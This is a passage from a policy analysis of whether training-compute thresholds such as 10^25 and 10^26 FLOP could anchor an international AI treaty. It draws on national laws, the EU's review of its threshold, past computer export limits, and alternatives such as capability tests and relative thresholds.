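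China applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members did not agree to admit it. It has therefore observed some of the limits without a vote on changes to them, which is the position Cai rejects for AI. A treaty negotiated with China from the start would avoid this problem even if it used the same figure of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

The most important difference is that the missile regime limits exports, whereas a compute figure would apply to development at home. China remained free to build missiles of any range for its own forces, but a compute trigger would require reports on domestic AI development, and a ceiling would prohibit some of it. China's promises of the 1990s are therefore fairly good evidence that it could accept a foreign number for a limited duty, but poor evidence that it would accept one as a limit on its own strength.

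The same missile figures, though written for exports, became a limit on South Korea's own arsenal. Under a 1979 understanding with the United States, the country had kept its ballistic missiles to a range of 180 kilometres. In January 2001 the two governments raised this to 300 kilometres with a payload of 500 kilograms, and South Korea joined the regime two months later. Because North Korea's missiles kept improving, the allies raised the range limit to 800 kilometres in 2012 and abolished the restrictions in 2021. South Korea accepted its limit from an ally that protected it, an arrangement the United States could not offer China.

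Washington could still offer China advanced chips, which could serve the purpose that satellites and computers served in the 1990s. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thought it very important for China to stop the "spiral" of export controls. Bessent, however, said in Cyprus Mail's *Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions ‘should involve humans’* (2026) that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own. This suggests that an offer limited to the H200 might win few concessions. Access to better chips would be worth more to China and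 harder for Washington to give up.

### South Korea's choice of 10^26

South Korea is the clearest case of a government that had no compute figure and then reportedly took one from existing law. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to reduce risks throughout an AI system's life and be able to respond to accidents if the system's cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. The draft decree of late 2025 set the level at 10^26 FLOP, and accounts of the final decree give the same figure. Legal summaries of the draft describe further conditions, such as whether the system uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Reaching the figure would then not be enough on its own, so the rule would be narrower than the European presumption at 10^25.

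The science ministry has described its general policy as minimum regulation, which explains why it would prefer a high threshold but not why the figure is 10^26. When the law took effect, officials reportedly said that no model, Korean or foreign, yet met the criteria. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had already trained models above 10^26 FLOP, so the officials were either relying on the other conditions or did not accept the estimates. In either case, the government chose a rule that would not immediately burden Korean developers.

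South Korea's choice of 10^26 FLOP is some evidence that states without a figure draw on existing ones. It could have written 5 × 10^25 or 10^27, but it used a number already in American law. Precedent may have narrowed its options to 10^25 and 10^26, and it may then have chosen 10^26 because that figure suited its industry. This would roughly match the modest role of focal points in the bargaining experiments. However, this is a single case, and South Korea is an American ally with its own reasons to keep its rules close to those of its trading partners.

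South Korea's decree also gives 10^26 FLOP some standing outside the United States, so a Chinese delegation that disliked an American figure could describe it as Korean as well. South Korea would have reason to support the figure in treaty talks, since a lower one would require the government to amend its decree and could bring Korean companies under the duties sooner.

### Britain, Japan and India

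Britain has studied compute thresholds without adopting one. In February 2024 its government suggested that future binding rules could identify the most capable models by a combination of training compute and test performance, but it proposed no number. A new government promised legislation on the most powerful models that July, but no such law has followed. Britain would probably accept either figure as a first filter, since its own proposal gave compute that role. It also has a stake in the outcome because Google DeepMind, though owned by an American company, has its main base in London, and inspectors might need to work there.

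Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and gives officials power to investigate and advise, but it imposes no fines. Japan also led the G7 process that produced the voluntary code of 2023, which has no compute figure. Japan has no figure of its own, so a reporting trigger at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would not conflict with one. Accepting mandatory duties would be a larger step for Japan than choosing between the two figures, especially as Epoch lists no Japanese model above 10^25.

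India has come closer to regulating the release of AI models than to setting a compute threshold. In March 2024 its technology ministry advised companies to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after protests from start-ups. National guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing law and set no compute threshold. India would therefore have no threshold of its own to defend, but its government might resist duties that could slow a young industry.

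India's experience with the missile regime suggests that an AI treaty would probably appeal to it more if signing brought access to chips, models or other countries' reports. India spent years outside the regime, where it gained little from the range limit and suffered American sanctions in 1992 over a deal for Russian rocket engines. BrahMos, a cruise missile it developed with Russia, had a range of 290 kilometres, just under the limit that Russia had to respect as a member. India joined in 2016, when membership promised better access to technology and a voice in the rules, and then extended the missile's range.

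## How the figures go out of date and what could replace them

A compute threshold is less stable than the missile regime's 300-kilometre limit, which dates from 1987, because models trained with 10^25 or 10^26 operations become more capable each year and more developers can afford to train them. A treaty that adopted either figure would need a way to change it, or it would end up regulating different models from the ones its drafters had in mind. The evidence comes from estimates of technical progress, the EU's unfinished review of its own figure, and the history of export limits on computers.

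### What a fixed figure captures over time

Algorithmic efficiency improves as researchers find better model designs, data and training methods. If it improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed to reach the same level of ability after t years is:

compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023, about 3.1 years before December 2026. At a threefold annual improvement, the total gain over that period is 3^3.1, or about 30. A model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP when he signed the order would take about 3 × 10^24 in December 2026, a third of the European figure. Other rates give very different results:

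| Annual gain in efficiency | Compute needed in December 2026 to match 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 7.9 × 10^22 | 12 months |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues for Epoch AI, which compared the prediction errors of 231 language models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of five to 14 months. Across that interval alone, the answer ranges from 6 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Newer estimates of sixfold or more are at least as uncertain, and tend to rely on test scores, which also reflect better fine-tuning and reasoning.

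Zhipu's GLM-4.6 used about an eighth as much compute as its predecessor, GLM-4-Plus, which came out about 13 months earlier. This suggests that efficiency improves by well over threefold a year, but it is a single pair of models, and both compute totals are estimates.

Better evidence would require training large models with and without each improvement to see how much it contributed. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, call such experiments prohibitively expensive and ask whether the authorities could fund a limited set of them.

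Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year since 2020. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models and covers a growing number of ordinary ones. Correcting the first problem requires lowering the threshold, but correcting the second requires raising it.

When negotiators agreed on the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, it covered GPT-4 and little else. To keep covering every model as capable as GPT-4, they would have had to lower it to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026 if efficiency tripled each year. To keep covering only the largest models, they would have had to raise it to about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP if training compute grew fivefold each year. These two thresholds differ by a factor of more than three thousand. Erben and colleagues ask the EU to choose between the two purposes, because the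 technical evidence can't settle the matter.

A ceiling has a clearer purpose, since its supporters want to stop developers from building models above some level of ability, so they would want the ceiling to fall over time. If a treaty permanently fixed a ceiling at 10^25 FLOP in December 2026, developers could match a 10^26 model from that date by early 2029 if efficiency improved threefold a year, or by spring 2028 if it improved sixfold. A government that gave way on the figure would concede a delay of one or two years, assuming the ceiling did not slow research. Erben and colleagues think efficiency gains probably apply to models of every size, but developers may need large experiments to discover them.

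### Compute that a training total can miss

Developers increasingly improve their models after pre-training, using compute that some training totals leave out. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training, to improve the model's reasoning, and say they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier. If another developer spent 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and the same amount afterwards, a treaty that counted only pre-training would put the total at 10^25 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^25.

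The EU's cumulative total includes later training, but some computation is still hard to classify. In self-play, a model produces its own practice material, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did by playing board games against itself. Most of this computation resembles ordinary use of a model, but its purpose is training. Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that contributes directly to the finished model's parameters, with a short list of exceptions. They also warn that any definition encourages developers to look for designs that meet its wording but avoid its purpose.

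None of these totals includes the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10^14 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first reasons through 50,000 tokens, it needs about a hundred times as much. The answer may be much better, but the training total stays the same. Over 50 trillion tokens, the model would use 10^25 FLOP, the amount of training compute above which the extra European duties apply.

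Better prompts, fine-tuning and tools can be worth a five- to thirtyfold increase in training compute, so the figures in the table above could be too high. If that gain came on top of a threefold annual improvement, a model trained with between 1 × 10^23 and 7 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2026 could match an unimproved 10^26 model of October 2023. This estimate probably counts some progress twice, since developers make many of the same improvements when they train a newer model.

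A treaty could count the compute a model uses after release, but then nobody would know the total before training. A model might cross the threshold simply because it became popular. Negotiators would lose the early warning that was the main reason for counting compute, so a separate rule for heavily used models seems better than combining compute from training and later use in one figure.

### The EU's dispute over its own figure

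The EU's legislators expected to revise 10^25. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, calls it an initial threshold. It says the figure should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and that tests of ability should supplement it. According to the European Commission, a revision could change the value or add thresholds.

Pressure to adjust the EU threshold grew in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had cost a fraction of its rivals' models. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that many models were probably above the threshold and that DeepSeek had shown a developer could reach the frontier with less compute. He said the threshold should be adjusted over time but did not say in which direction.

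The politics favoured a higher figure. In a report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had cited the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models as a burden on innovation. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked European regulation, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to cut red tape. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the figure to reduce the burden on their companies. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September and did not want to tie the revision to its wider simplification of digital law.

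Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has warned of severe risks from the technology, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the classification. Orrick notes that the Act already allowed rebuttal but put the burden of proof on the provider. A workable rebuttal process would make an outdated figure less of a problem, because companies with harmless models above the threshold could avoid the heavier duties without waiting for the threshold to be revised.

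In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts, which do not represent the Commission's position. In one, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They thought 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They acknowledged that better algorithms were a reason to lower the figure. As reasons to raise it, they noted that a regulator can evaluate only a limited number of models and that society may adapt to abilities that once seemed dangerous. They also recommended reviews twice a year.

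Their preferred figure of 10^26 FLOP might not keep the number of models that low for long. Epoch AI's central projection is that about 30 notable models will be above it at the start of 2027. Some of these will be older models that no longer need much attention. But the Commission could take months to adopt the higher figure, and by then it could already cover more than 20 models.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argued in November that the EU had moved away from its principle of technological neutrality by relying on compute thresholds. Under that principle, rules should regulate what a technology does without favouring particular designs. The same criticism would apply equally to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

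In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, relying on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The Commission had moved the criteria for systemic risk down its list, so it planned to review the number before working out the other tests meant to accompany it. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not changed the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged an update.

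The 10^25 figure was apparently still in force more than a year and a half after Regnier's comments, despite two further opportunities to change it. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary of the amendments to the Act that took effect in July, covers delays for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and simpler paperwork for smaller firms, but no new compute threshold. The member states' representatives on the AI Board met on 18 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes their review of technological developments but mentions no proposal to revise the figure.

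The Commission may have found a way to manage without changing the 10^25 threshold. Its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said officials had sent safety questions to about ten firms with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Epoch's list already had 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, and more have probably passed it since. By choosing which companies to question first, the AI Office can concentrate on the frontier much as it would under a higher threshold, although every company above 10^25 still has the legal duties.

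### Whether a figure under revision still attracts agreement

In Schelling's theory, a negotiator can hold firm at a number where everyone expects the talks to stop. A public review of that number makes this harder. If EU negotiators refused to go above 10^25, another delegation could point out that France, Germany and the Commission's own outside experts had already asked for a higher figure. 10^25 would still be conspicuous, but other delegations would have less reason to think the EU was committed to it.

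However, the EU's experience also shows that a criticised number can last a long time. Most participants in the dispute agreed that 10^25 needed revision, but their reasons supported different changes. A government worried about burdens on industry wants a higher number, while someone worried about efficient models may want a lower one. Once the figure is open to change, each can ask for something else as well, and keeping 10^25 avoids that argument. The Commission was also busy preparing to enforce the Act, which may have contributed to the delay.

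A treaty figure would probably be harder to change. The Commission can act largely by itself, whereas treaty parties usually need each other's consent. A state that had accepted a low ceiling in return for chips could refuse to discuss the ceiling without also discussing the chips. The difficulty of reopening the bargain would protect an adopted number, even if all the parties thought it outdated, but would not help them agree on one in the first place.

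If the EU did move to 10^26 before talks began, 10^25 would become a much weaker alternative. The EU, California, New York and South Korea would then all use the same number, and 10^25 would remain mainly in the US Treasury's investment rule. In the game between States A and B, even B, which preferred the lower figure, would do better if only 10^26 were conspicuous than if both numbers were. The EU could therefore make agreement on a trigger more likely by changing its own law first, but it might prefer to wait so that it could offer the change as a concession.

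This choice could arise in practice. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and that Virkkunen was pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. As reported, the effort does not include a compute threshold. If negotiators took up the subject, the EU might have to defend a figure abroad while deciding whether to replace it at home.

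### What happened to limits on computer exports

Export controls on computers show what governments do when technology quickly overtakes a numerical limit. From the early 1990s the United States and its allies rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1995 the Clinton administration announced controls that divided countries into four groups. In the third group, which included China and Russia, civilian buyers could obtain computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence, and military buyers could obtain computers of up to 2,000.

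| Announced | Licence limit for civilian buyers in the third group (MTOPS) | Increase over the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

Officials left the limit unchanged for nearly four years, then raised it five times in 30 months, to 27 times its original value. They were trying to keep it above the performance of mass-market computers. In 1999, Apple's new Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to fall under the export restrictions, and the company used this to advertise it, with pictures of tanks.

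Domestic law slowed the changes. In 1997 Congress required exporters to give notice before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to countries in the third group. It also made the president wait 180 days before a higher level could take effect, and later shortened the wait to 60 days. A treaty would face the same problem if each party's legislature had to approve every new figure.

The new limits were not especially conspicuous numbers, and a foreign negotiator would not be expected to think of 12,300 without having seen it in a rule. American officials set each limit by looking at the computers that manufacturers were about to sell, so they did not need a number that other governments would guess. Frequent revision could also make a compute threshold less conspicuous. If governments adjusted 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^26 and then to 2.3 × 10^26, the figure would become the product of a technical review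 and lose the simplicity that made it a focal point.

Raising the limit did not stop buyers from connecting many computers below it to get the performance of a machine above it. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, concluded that MTOPS was outdated and that controls on individual machines could not prevent such linking. A rule based on the total compute of a training run avoids this form of the problem because it counts the compute from all the chips. But developers can still combine models, for example by training one on the answers of another.

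In 2006 the United States replaced the measure with "adjusted peak performance", as it had agreed with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 governments that coordinates such controls. The new measure counts only high-precision calculations on decimal numbers. It multiplies the speed of vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, by 0.9 and the speed of other processors by 0.3. A machine built for scientific work therefore scores higher than a cluster of ordinary chips with the same theoretical speed. The first limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, and by the early 2020s the members had raised it to 70 trillion.

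These increases show that an international group can change a number repeatedly even when it decides by consensus. The members met regularly to revise their lists, and most of them had companies that wanted to sell more computers. Parties to a reporting trigger might similarly share an interest in raising it as models above the old figure became common. They would not share an interest in raising a ceiling, because that would help whichever country was ready to train larger models.

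The United States also had to change the measure used in its AI chip controls within a year. The rules of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the connection test and added one based on performance per unit of chip area. A treaty organisation would need the power to change both the threshold and how it counts training compute, or developers could adjust their models in similar ways.

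### A threshold relative to the largest run

A treaty could set its threshold relative to the largest training run. Erben and colleagues suggest one-tenth of the largest known run as a possible rule. The threshold would then rise as the largest run grew, and the number of models above it would stay fairly steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028. They expect the number of new models above a fixed threshold to increase each year.

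A threshold of "one-tenth of the largest run" is simple enough to be a focal point. Schelling's example of government contributions to UNRRA was also a rule, which set each country's contribution at 1 per cent of its national product. But no important law uses a relative compute threshold, and negotiators might ask why the fraction should be one-tenth when one-fifth is just as easy to remember.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. The largest run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which gives a trigger of 5 × 10^25. If the largest run has followed Epoch's trend to 3 × 10^27, the trigger should be 3 × 10^26, six times as high. Rounding to the nearest power of ten would help in this case, because both triggers round to 10^26 on a logarithmic scale. A treaty organisation could collect the totals confidentially each year and publish only the rounded figure, so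 developers would know the threshold before they began training.

The rule would also give the leading developer some control over everyone's duties. By training one exceptionally large model, a company could raise the threshold and exempt its own older models and its competitors' smaller ones. Basing the threshold on the average of the several largest runs would weaken this effect. Erben and colleagues suggest something similar, a threshold based on the overall growth trend in frontier models.

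A ceiling set relative to the largest run so far makes less sense. If the treaty limited new runs to a tenth of that size, nobody could set a new record and the ceiling would never move. If it allowed runs twice that size, developers could keep doubling their compute. A ceiling that fell by a fixed factor each year would be more useful. If it started at 10^25 FLOP and fell threefold annually, it would reach about 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft, in a little over two years. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller facilities.

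### Capability tests

A threshold based on a model's abilities would avoid the efficiency problem. American federal policy has moved in this direction with Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, which relies on a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and apparently names no FLOP figure. A classified test is a poor focal point for a treaty because other states cannot converge on a score they are not allowed to know, although secrecy may be sensible for a government that doesn't want to tell attackers which skills it is looking for. The United States would have to share the test or persuade its partners to trust the results.

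A public measure would at least let every delegation see the same score. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, suggests combining results from many tests. Models that do well on one test often do well on others, so principal components analysis, a statistical method, can reduce the results to one or a few numbers. A regulator could then see which models are close to the most advanced, the comparison the AI Act uses to define high-impact capabilities.

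Such a score is hard to use in a treaty because it means little outside the set of tests that produced it. Whether a round score such as 100 indicates danger depends on the scale, which the regulator has to recalculate when it replaces a test. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports a capability-based option but warns that models quickly reach the top of existing tests and that there are no standard methods. It accepts compute as an imperfect substitute for now. Virkkunen also told reporters that evaluating the models was becoming harder and required expertise and time.

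A description in words could be more conspicuous than a score. "Able to break into a protected network without human help" marks a difference in kind, much as "no gas" did for Schelling, and diplomats from any country could understand and remember it. They would still need to decide how well protected the network had to be, how often the model had to succeed and who would run the test. Governments might agree on the words and still have most of their disagreement left to settle. A capability threshold would also take effect too late to stop the training run that crosses it, so a treaty would probably still need a compute figure to decide in advance which models to test.

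### Spending, company size and users

Legislators have also used round numbers in dollars. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 combined 10^26 FLOP with a training cost of $100 million. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill replaced the cost test with a revenue threshold of $500 million, like California's. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, which lists criteria for designating models that fall below the compute threshold, includes estimated training cost, time and energy use as indicators of the amount of computation.

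As chips get cheaper, a spending threshold allows more compute. At the illustrative two dollars per chip-hour used earlier, $100 million buys about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If a dollar bought 30 per cent more operations each year, the same sum would buy about 2 × 10^26 after three years. The largest training runs are growing much faster than that, so the number of models above the threshold would still increase. A spending threshold also doesn't adjust for better algorithms, which let a developer train a more capable model for the same money.

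The larger problem for an agreement with China is that prices differ between countries. A state can provide cheap electricity, lend chips to a company or build its data centre, and export controls can make the same chip cost more in Beijing than in California. The parties would have to agree on an accounting method and an exchange rate before the $100 million meant the same thing to each. Revenue is easier to find in public accounts, but a revenue threshold would miss a government laboratory with no sales.

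A threshold could also be based on the number of users. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose a trigger based on a model's reach, with reporting thresholds for providers, to complement compute and capability. The AI Act already presumes that a model has wide reach once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. China's draft rule on human-like chatbots used one million registered users, so Chinese negotiators would be more familiar with such a threshold than with a FLOP figure. But a user threshold would miss a dangerous model that a company kept for its own researchers, and it could not apply to training, so it would suit a treaty about public services better than one about frontier development.

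### A move to 10^27

The simplest replacement for the two legal figures is the next power of ten, 10^27 FLOP. It is just as round, negotiators would not need a new way of counting, and no government could claim it as its own. It is also close to where the European threshold would be if it had kept pace with the largest training runs since 2023. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay already use it as a ceiling.

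10^27 FLOP has no position in law comparable to that of 10^25 or 10^26, so it is harder to explain why the parties should stop there and not at 10^28. As a reporting trigger in late 2026, it would cover no model with a public compute estimate. That would appeal to companies but make the trigger nearly useless to a government that wanted reports at once. As a ceiling, it might be below the undisclosed training compute of some existing American models.

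States could instead agree on a sequence of thresholds. A treaty might start at 10^26 FLOP and move to 10^27 once more models exceeded the first figure than inspectors could handle. Everyone could anticipate each step, and the parties would agree on the conditions for moving before they knew whose models would benefit. At fivefold annual growth, the largest runs increase tenfold about every 17 months, so the first move could come soon after ratification. The treaty organisation would still need authority to include efficient models below the threshold, because each increase would leave more of them out.
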